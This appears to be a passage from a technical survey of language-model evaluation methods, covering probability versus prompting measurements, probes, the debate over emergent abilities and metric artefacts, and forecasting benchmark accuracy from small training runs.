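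Scoring the full generated text is closer to what a user sees, but it needs a length limit and a rule for identifying correct answers. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on 150 mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Of the 450 Qwen outputs, 49 reached the limit before giving an answer, compared with 5 of 300 for DeepSeek. These outputs count the same as wrong answers in the accuracy score, although a higher limit might have let the models finish. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, none of the DeepSeek outputs reached the limit before giving an answer.

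The recognition rule mattered even more. An automatic check for mathematical equivalence put DeepSeek 7.89 points behind Qwen. Yang and Hou then had three language models re-examine answers that the check might have wrongly rejected, and counted such an answer as correct only if all three agreed. This put DeepSeek 6.89 points ahead. They warn that the re-examination covered 70 DeepSeek outputs but only 24 from Qwen. That difference can't explain the reversal, because apart from outputs cut off without an answer, only four rejected Qwen outputs were not re-examined, and they were worth at most 0.9 points. Nobody re-examined the answers that the automatic check had accepted.

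### Asking for a judgement or comparing probabilities

A researcher can test whether a model knows a rule of grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a correct and an incorrect sentence, or by showing it both and asking which is better. Hu and Levy (2023) argued in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that these are different tests. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Asking the model which word should come next also tests whether it can understand the question and report the result.

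Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with prompting on six models, with tasks ranging from predicting a word to judging sentences. Direct probabilities nearly always did as well as prompting or better, and the two approaches agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. They concluded that failing a prompted test doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, though they didn't claim that prompting is useless.

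The probability method has its own confounds, because a sentence's probability also depends on word frequency and subject matter. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that models give every string some probability, so no natural cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which differ in one small respect, so that these effects largely cancel.

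Later results don't all favour probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Comparing the two sentences' probabilities was more accurate than chance in every model, and more accurate than prompting the model to choose between them in the small ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, prompting was much more accurate, reaching 95.3 per cent in the best case.

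Pasternak attributes this to models rarely writing capitals or bold type unasked, which adds noise to the probabilities of both sentences. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual emphasis with random strings of symbols around the word. Accuracy fell under both methods, but it fell further for probabilities, and the number of cases where the forced choice did significantly better rose from five to twelve. This is decent evidence for the explanation, though it comes from one narrow area of language. Pasternak suggests that probabilities test something like production and prompting tests something like comprehension, in which case neither method is a faulty version of the other.

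Another problem with prompted choices is that many models favour one position. Babarytskyi and colleagues showed each Ukrainian pair twice, with the order swapped. Ten of the 19 models picked the same sentence both times on fewer than 5 per cent of pairs, where random picking would give about 50. Gemma 3 12B did so on 19 per cent, yet its prompted accuracy was 0.846.

Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute that high score to the position preference, but their formula suggests another explanation. Let d be the log-probability margin that the model gives the correct sentence for its content, and b the bonus it gives the first position. The margins in the two orders are d + b and d − b, and the paper scores their mean, which is d. With d = 0.5 and b = 3, the model picks the same letter in both orders but is still scored as correct. If b is roughly constant, the 0.846 reflects real information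 about grammar that a user would rarely see in the model's answers.

Some researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the network's internal activations, instead of using the model's output. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from ones with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs, the probes got 80 to 88 per cent right across six models, compared with 75 to 80 per cent for log-probability per token. The probes were worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is desirable in a test of grammar.

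Results differ widely between phenomena, which the averages don't show. For words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.91 and probabilities 0.67 to 0.72. For ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words, probabilities scored higher than the probes in all six models.

For reflexives, as in "The cats licked themselves", whether probabilities or probes do better depends on the metric. Within pairs, probabilities were right 98 or 99 per cent of the time and the probes 90 to 98 per cent. Wang and colleagues also calculated AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscores a randomly chosen ungrammatical one from any pair. The probes had the higher AUC in every model, at 0.78 to 0.93 against 0.65 to 0.69 for probabilities. Unrelated sentences differ in many ways besides grammar, and those differences also affect their probabilities.

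Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found a similar split in 25 models using a simpler probe. On the same pairs, the probes scored from 13.4 points below probabilities to 6.9 points above, and tended to do better in larger models. Probes did better on some grammatical contrasts in nearly every model, while probabilities did better on others. Li and Kim call the methods complementary. A probe can find a distinction that never affects the output, so it is a poor guide to what the model will write.

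### Models that reason before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning has usually settled on an answer by the time it reaches the answer token. The probability of that token given the reasoning is then close to 0 or 1, and mostly shows whether the model sticks to its own conclusion. The probability of answer a to question q also depends on which chain of reasoning r the model happens to write:

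p(a | q) = Σ p(r | q) × p(a | q, r), summed over all possible chains.

Summing over every chain is infeasible, but a researcher can sample n of them and average p(a | q, r). Suppose seven chains out of ten give the right answer a probability of 0.99, and three give it 0.01. The average is 0.70, whereas any single chain would give a value near 0 or 1. The probabilities must be averaged before taking the logarithm. Averaging the ten log-probabilities and converting back gives 0.25, because the three low probabilities have very negative logarithms that pull the average down.

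When the answer tokens are this close to certain, the average is approximately the share of chains that reach the answer. Its standard error is therefore about √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.14 with ten chains and 0.05 with a hundred. The average loses much of the precision of reading probabilities directly, and rare answers again require many samples.

*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, scores reasoning questions by the per-token probability of the answer given the question and the model's generated reasoning. With one sampled chain per question, this score can still give a fair average over a large benchmark, but it gives little information about any single question. Turning reasoning off, as *Anosognosia in LLMs* does, makes the one-pass metrics usable again, but the results then describe the model without its reasoning, which may be much weaker.

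### Access to token probabilities

All of this is straightforward with a model whose weights are public, but commercial interfaces restrict it. Hu and Levy report that in 2023 OpenAI stopped giving log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In 2025, according to *MORABLES*, a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens. In March 2026, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* had no access to log-probabilities from its closed models, so it scored those models, but not the open ones, by their generated text. A gap between the two groups may therefore partly come from the scoring.

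Researchers should check what a provider returns for its newest model before designing a study around it. A list of the top 20 tokens is usually enough for lettered options, and in *MORABLES* the letters consistently appeared in it. Even the top 200 can miss some. In the May 2026 audit, they included every valid letter for only 78.6 per cent of questions on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test, though the missing letters had negligible probability. If a wrong answer is missing from the list, its probability is no higher than that of the last token shown, so a minimum for the logit difference can still be calculated. Scoring a fixed sentence is harder, because any of its tokens may fall outside the list.

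## Does an ability appear suddenly with scale?

In 2022 a group of researchers, many of them at Google, listed dozens of tasks that small language models failed and large ones could do, with little visible progress in between. The following year, three researchers at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from how people had scored the models. The dispute conflates three questions that can have different answers for the same ability: whether the curve of performance against scale is sharp, whether anyone could have predicted the rise from smaller models, and whether the network's internal workings changed.

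### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

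They also describe a case in which people drew the wrong conclusion from a flat curve. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 stayed at chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation for sudden jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer fell with scale even among small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They judged the explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks and because they could not predict from the loss curves where accuracy would rise sharply.

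### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned this explanation into a small mathematical model. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N,

loss(N) = (c/N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. The correct token's probability, exp(−loss), is then

p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^a),

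which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the scorer gives credit only for an exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent,

exact match ≈ p(N)^L,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p(N)). For a five-token answer and a = 1/2, the numbers are:

| Relative model size | Probability per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
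| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 3.8 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 43 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 1,180 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The second and third rows each average one fewer wrong token than the row before, but exact match rises by 14 points from the first row to the second and by 42 points from the second to the third.

On the usual logarithmic size axis, the exponent L shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. Raising p to the power L multiplies the loss by L, which in a power law has the same effect as dividing the model's size by L^(1/a). With a = 1/2, a model must be 25 times larger to do as well on five tokens as on one. The rise looks sudden partly because accuracy at the low end of the curve is now so small that a short test records zero. A model that guesses digits at random gets one right a tenth of the time, but five in a row only once in 100,000 tries. Researchers also have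 few model sizes to plot, so most of the rise can fall between two points. Schaeffer and colleagues list small test sets and too few large models as contributing causes alongside the metric.

They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. With p = 0.9 on every token of a five-token answer, exact match could be as low as 0.5, if no answer contained more than one error, or as high as 0.9, if all the errors fell in the same answers.

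Forced-choice accuracy has a threshold instead of an exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes this kind of score as the probability that a continuous quantity exceeds a cut-off. A threshold on each item doesn't guarantee a jump in the benchmark average, which rises more abruptly when the items are more alike. Suppose the average margin in favour of the right answer starts one unit below the cut-off and rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in compute. If the items' margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the share above the cut-off from 16 to 84 per cent. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a unit, the share rises from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent.

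### What the Stanford group tested

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply as model size increased. They rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the right answer. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

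Next they kept accuracy as the metric and generated more test questions. Every model scored above chance, including the smallest, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as the formula predicts. This test is more persuasive than the first because it doesn't require a different definition of success.

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models with reported jumps, so they turned to published BIG-Bench results. Only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics had any jumps in a list that Wei had annotated by hand. Forced-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. That fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, but these are also two of the most common ways to score a benchmark, so they would make up many of the cases on any list. The researchers also warn that some jumps could appear by chance, because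 BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes almost 90,000 combinations.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the Brier score to rescore LaMDA's public outputs on tasks where forced-choice accuracy had jumped with scale, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct seemed to appear at a particular size. They got a similar result by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created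 any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are probably artefacts, and they do not deny that language models can have real ones.

### Is partial credit the right measure?

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute the use of edit distance in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000, and edit distance scores it above an answer that is closer in value but has more wrong tokens. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, rejects any partial credit for arithmetic, because a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37.

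Both are good reasons not to use edit distance as a measure of arithmetic skill, but they are weaker objections to the claim that the models were changing gradually. If a larger model gets more digits right, its output has improved before the first fully correct answer, whether or not the improvement is useful to a user. Users still experience a sharp change, so a company deciding when to release a calculator should look at exact match. A researcher asking whether the model is improving should look at both exact match and edit distance.

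Berti and colleagues also object to the graphs made with extra test data, which use a logarithmic scale for accuracy. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy rises from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent between the two largest model sizes, and they ask why that isn't a jump. The rise is a jump on an ordinary scale. The logarithmic scale makes the small models' earlier progress visible, which matters for prediction, but it doesn't make the later rise smaller.

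They also argue that the cut-off of 100 for the "emergence score" used to search BIG-Bench is too strict, and that tasks scoring between 20 and 100 might also qualify. The score is roughly the full range of a model family's results divided by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. Their own example, with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, scores only 8.5, so it would fail the looser test too. A worse problem is that the score depends mostly on how flat the early results are. Results of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 90 per cent would score 890, because the typical step is so small. Exact match and forced-choice accuracy are the metrics most likely to produce a flat start.

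Some jumps remain even under metrics that give partial credit. Wei points to a BIG-Bench task that asks models to convert text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the loss has a large kink. Berti and colleagues mention French-to-English translation, where performance jumps when measured with BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference. This example is weaker because BLEU takes a geometric mean over sequences of one to four words, so a zero for any one length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that "hello there general" can score 0 against an identical reference because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

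### Smooth improvement below the level of chance

The most serious challenge to the Brier-score result came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, testing them on twelve benchmarks after roughly every 43 billion tokens of training, and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes followed the same curve.

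Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score. Both are continuous, and both showed the same tipping point as accuracy. The Brier score had also improved earlier, above a loss of 2.2, but they argue that this early improvement had nothing to do with answering questions. Consider two models that ignore the question:

| Model | Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Mean Brier score |
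|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Never prefers a letter | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A model that moves gradually from the first row to the second halves its Brier score, but its predictions still contain no information about the correct answers. Only a score below 0.75 is better than an uninformed guess.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LaMDA. The published Brier scores look too low for the standard formula, so they suppose that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options. Chance would then be 0.25 for two options, 0.19 for four and 0.16 for five, and only the largest LaMDA model would beat it. If that guess is right, most of the smooth curve shows models that did not beat chance becoming less confidently wrong, which would be poor evidence that the ability itself grew gradually.

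The probability of the correct answer can similarly mislead, because it also rises when all the options become more probable, as they do when a model learns what sort of text belongs in an answer. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found smooth progress on BIG-Bench tasks where performance had seemed to jump. Du and colleagues reply that the wrong options in that study also became more probable, and that the probabilities of right and wrong options began to separate only towards the end of training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise treats the issue as a matter of how to read a metric against the task's baseline, as well as whether the metric is continuous.

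The tipping point is a sharp change of slope. Scores are flat above a loss of 2.2 and climb gradually below it. Having to learn to answer with a letter may explain part of the delay, but not all of it, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and the word problems don't require a letter as an answer. Du and colleagues think the four late benchmarks improved later because they are harder. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer, so models trained on other data can't be compared with it directly.

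*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) later studied models that learn facts from a small, dense collection mixed into ordinary web text. Berti and colleagues report that when synthetic biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A second threshold depended on model size, and both thresholds also appeared in the validation loss.

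### Training the same model many times

Most graphs of ability against scale show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with 200 different random seeds for each size. Changing the seed changes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

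At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The most common outcome jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy rose gradually for the most part, as did the average accuracy of those runs. On a similar counting task, the researchers could pick one seed that gave a sharp curve and another that gave a nearly straight line.

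Single runs are unreliable here, as a simple example shows. Suppose failed runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 95, and the chance of success rises from 0.3 at one model size to 0.7 at the next. The average score then rises from 32 to 68 per cent. Someone who trains one model of each size will see a jump from 5 to 95 about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), no change 42 per cent of the time, and a drop from 95 to 5 the other 9 per cent.

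Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups were an artefact of exact match. They replaced it with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer, and still found two groups. They then moved to a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values and continued training on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in:

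| Share of MMLU in the training mix | Accuracy across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

An accuracy near zero on a four-option test means the model wasn't producing valid letters, so these runs differed first in whether they had learned the answer format. At 10 per cent MMLU, the distribution of loss across runs also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak at p < 0.001. In some settings, the loss separated runs into groups that didn't show up in accuracy, particularly among the weak runs trained on 5 per cent MMLU. There, a continuous metric made the results look less smooth, whereas it had made GPT-3's arithmetic results look smoother. The ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

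The split into two groups appeared abruptly. In the addition task, no run succeeded with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer, but some runs succeeded as soon as the network reached that size. This looks like a real minimum capacity, but a typical run succeeds only at a much larger size, so a researcher with one run per size could put the threshold far too high. How far this applies to the largest models is unknown, because nobody can afford to train one 80 times.

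Berti and colleagues describe another study, by Sun and Wang, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of models from a public leaderboard. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it appears, because models from different developers may pass the same threshold at different sizes. Pooling them would then give a gradual curve even if every family had jumped.

### Smooth averages made of abrupt changes

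Averaging over tokens can hide jumps in the same way, even in the loss, which both sides of the dispute treat as smooth. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) recorded the loss on individual tokens across model sizes and found that it fell abruptly at one size for some tokens and gradually for others. The paper suggests that predicting the first kind of token depends on a single piece of knowledge or skill, and predicting the second kind depends on many.

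Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried this much further with more than 110 training runs, on models of up to 6 billion parameters and as many as 300 billion tokens of text. The average loss followed the usual power law. Single tokens mostly did not. Their loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. Wang and colleagues describe the loss of token i at point x in training with an S-curve,

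lossᵢ(x) ≈ endᵢ + Δᵢ [1 − σ(λᵢ(x − τᵢ))],

where σ is the logistic function, τᵢ is the time of the drop, Δᵢ its size and λᵢ its sharpness. The drops had similar shapes but very different times, with many early and fewer and fewer later on.

The average loss can fall smoothly even if each token's loss drops abruptly. Suppose every token's loss falls by the same amount Δ, and F(x) is the share of tokens that have dropped by training step x. The average loss is then its starting value minus Δ × F(x). If the drops are spread throughout training, F rises smoothly. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the slope of the real loss curve from the distribution of drop times and a single shape shared by all the drops. This also worked when they varied the amount of training data or the model size instead of the training step.

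The first plateau is the informative part because the softmax can't explain it. If a token's logit had risen steadily relative to its competitors, the loss would have fallen from the beginning. An S-curve will fit many noisy declines, though, and Wang and colleagues say they use it to locate the main drop and don't claim that learning is exactly logistic. Two results suggest that the drop times are more than artifacts of the fit. The loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times in separate runs, and validation loss fell 11 per cent faster when the researchers gave more weight to text containing tokens whose loss was due to drop.

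Even the loss on one token can be an average, because predicting it may take several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small network to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. When the researchers grouped the tokens by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched the positions of the digits but did not separate the tokens that required a carry from those that didn't. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51 per cent of the tokens required one.

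Kangaslahti and colleagues then split each change in loss according to the direction in which the network's weights had moved. When they grouped the tokens by these partial curves, 97 per cent of the tokens in one group involved carrying. About 36 per cent of the new groups changed suddenly after the ordinary loss had flattened, compared with none of the old groups. The method needs frequent snapshots of the network, and choosing the directions takes a lot of computation. They have used it only on models of up to 40 million parameters, and they consider how best to choose the directions an open question.

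### Could anyone have foreseen the rise?

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo said that "the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in the same article that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metric will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Wei similarly said that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it let researchers forecast exact match, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

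The formula for exact match at least suggests a way to try. Taking logarithms gives

−ln(exact match) = L(c/N)^a,

so on logarithmic axes the left-hand side should fall in a straight line as N grows. Berti and colleagues quote these results for three-digit addition:

| Parameters | Accuracy | −ln(accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 4.61 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 2.53 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.22 |

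The accuracies of the two smaller models give a fair forecast of the leap from 8 to 80 per cent, a standard example of emergence. A line through the first two points has a slope of −0.78, and extending it to 175 billion parameters gives −ln(accuracy) = 0.34, or an accuracy of 72 per cent. The forecast is imprecise, since rounding in the two starting accuracies alone allows anything from about 60 to 83 per cent. It is also easy to find the right formula once the answer is known, and one success is weak evidence about other tasks.

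The method fails completely when the small models are at chance on a multiple-choice test. An accuracy of 25 per cent on MMLU carries no information because guessing would give the same score, whereas 1 per cent on addition is informative because guessing would almost never give the right sum. For tasks like MMLU, a forecaster needs a measurement that starts to change before accuracy does, but Du and colleagues found that the probability of the correct choice doesn't. Schaeffer's 2024 follow-up, with a different team, examines why these forecasts are so hard. Random variation between runs also makes forecasting harder, because a forecast has to give both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

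### Did the internal workings change?

The shape of a performance curve can't show whether an ability appears suddenly with scale. In steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a steady rise in log-odds produced an abrupt change in behaviour, with no sign of a new mechanism. With the hidden carrying skill, the network changed suddenly but the loss curve stayed smooth.

Clusters of training runs are better evidence, because they suggest that networks of the same size have settled on different solutions. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. On test sentences that told the rules apart, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. A score of 0 is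 a sign that a model had firmly learned the wrong rule. Averaging the runs would have hidden both groups.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for several continuous measures that change at the same point in training. It finds simultaneous breaks in word length, vocabulary and other statistics, and interprets them as a genuine reorganisation. Because the measures change together, the breaks are less likely to be an artefact of any one metric. But the measures all describe the text the model writes, so a single change in that text could move all of them.

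According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, metric choice explains some but not all of the reported cases, and researchers still can't say which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. Berti and colleagues propose looking for a circuit that develops along with the ability, then intervening on it to see whether the behaviour changes. They also want to be able to predict the behaviour from the circuit without using the rest of the network's weights. Researchers have begun to study a few abilities this way, but not most of the 137 on Wei's list.

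## Forecasting accuracy and choosing between training runs

Large training runs are so expensive that developers test ideas on small models first. Sometimes they want a forecast, such as the accuracy a large model will reach on a benchmark. Often they only need to decide something, such as which of two collections of text to train it on. Many small models score no better than chance, so instead of accuracy developers can measure something continuous, such as the probability of the correct answer, and hope that it predicts the large model's accuracy. This sometimes works, but it can also lead them to choose the wrong model.

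### Where the link with compute weakens

In a 2024 follow-up to the work on emergent abilities, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the step in the scoring at which performance stops tracking compute. They took each benchmark question separately and correlated a model family's scores on it with the training compute of each model or checkpoint. A correlation near 1 means that the score on that question rises steadily with compute. They repeated this for every score in the chain from log-probability to accuracy, with these results on ARC Challenge:

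| Score | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | Same (rank correlation) |
| Option-normalised probability | About 40% |
| Brier score | Little change |
| Forced-choice accuracy | Lower still |

Exponentiating preserves order, so it can't change a rank correlation. The large drop in correlation comes from dividing by the total probability of the options, the first step that involves the wrong answers. The metrics had the same order in 82 to 90 per cent of comparisons across benchmarks and model families, depending on the type of correlation.

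Ties explain part of the last drop in correlation, at the step to accuracy. A single question scores either 0 or 1, which produces ties that limit the rank correlation. Even a question that flips from wrong to right exactly once, halfway up the scale, can't have a correlation above about 0.87. If it flips a quarter of the way up, the limit is about 0.75. Ties don't explain the drop at normalisation, because the scores before and after it are both continuous.

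An example shows how the wrong options cause this. Suppose a smaller and a larger model answer the same four-option question:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of one wrong option | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of each other option | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Option-normalised probability | 0.60 | 0.38 |
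| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives 0.3 more probability to a wrong answer and 0.3 less to tokens outside the list. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0, but the log-probability of the correct answer stays the same because the rise in the options' total probability, from 0.5 to 0.8, exactly offsets the fall in the correct option's share of that total.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 on each of two questions. If the most probable wrong option has 0.25 on both, accuracy is 100 per cent. If it has 0.1 on one and 0.4 on the other, its average is still 0.25, but accuracy is 50 per cent. The Brier score doesn't help either, because it is calculated from the normalised probabilities.

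Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, as well as that of the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues found some reason to think this is possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together with compute. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers didn't try to predict a large model's accuracy from smaller models. Their correlations show which metrics change steadily with compute, but don't establish which metrics predict accuracy.

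### Forecasting a score or picking a winner

A common way to forecast accuracy goes through the loss on the correct answer. The forecaster fits two curves to the small models,

loss(C) = A/C^α + E,

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k(loss − L₀))) + b,

where C is training compute and the other letters are fitted constants. The wrong options make the second curve unreliable, because two models with the same loss on the correct answer can differ in accuracy.

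Magnusson and colleagues tested such forecasts in DataDecide, where the correct decisions are known. Their 1,050 models came in 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each size and each of the 25 collections of text. The billion-parameter models were the target. For each pair of collections, the winner is the one that gave the higher accuracy at that size, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three seeds. A method's decision accuracy is

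decision accuracy = pairs with the correct winner / all pairs.

The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and random guessing would get half of them right. Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation, equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80 per cent corresponds to a τ of 0.6.

The simplest method is to rank the collections by the accuracy of small models of one size. With 150 million parameters, this predicted the winner correctly about 80 per cent of the time, using about 2 per cent of the compute of a target run. None of eight ways of fitting curves did better with the same compute. Poor fit doesn't explain this, since the two-step forecast was off by 6.5 per cent of the true accuracy on average, compared with 42.9 per cent for a version that went straight from compute to accuracy.

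A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse choice between training runs. Suppose training on two collections leads to accuracies of 40 and 41 per cent. Forecasts of 45 and 46 are five points too high but pick the right collection, while forecasts of 41 and 40 are only one point off but pick the wrong one. Errors shared by all the candidates don't affect the choice. However, ranking collections at a single small model size can't show that one will overtake another as models grow, whereas a good curve could in principle predict this.

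Random variation between training runs limits the accuracy of any method. Suppose one collection is truly better by 1 point, and repeated runs on the same collection vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Comparing one run on each collection picks the better one 76 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, which Magnusson and colleagues saw for some collections even at the target size, this falls to 64 per cent.

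### When probability beats accuracy, and when it stops

Magnusson and colleagues also used continuous metrics instead of accuracy on the small models to predict accuracy at the target size. They adjusted all the probabilities for answer length. At most small sizes, using the probability of the correct answer led to decisions at least as good as using any other metric, and on five of the ten benchmarks it was clearly better than using accuracy. With continuous metrics, decision accuracy passed 80 per cent on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks at 0.01 per cent of the target compute, roughly the amount needed to train a model with 10 million parameters.

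The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, worked about as well, which is surprising because it contains no information about which answer is correct. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may show how much text about the subject a model was trained on. Training data with plenty of science makes all the answers to a science question more probable, and may also later produce a model that can distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones.

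The advantage disappears as the small models approach the target. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, accuracy tends to overtake both of these metrics, and their decision accuracy sometimes falls. Option-normalised probability and the margin over the strongest wrong option behave like accuracy, even though they are continuous. Whether a metric penalises probability on wrong answers therefore matters more than whether it is continuous.

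Splitting the correct answer's probability into S, the total probability of the options, and q, the correct option's share of that total, suggests why. In very small models, q is close to chance whatever the training text, so differences in accuracy are mostly noise, but S already differs between collections. Near the target size, q differs too, and accuracy depends only on q. If, at this size, one collection gives S = 0.50 and q = 0.50 on a typical question and another gives S = 0.35 and q = 0.60, the correct answer has a probability of 0.25 with the first and 0.21 with the second. The first collection therefore scores higher on this metric, although the model trained on the second is better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

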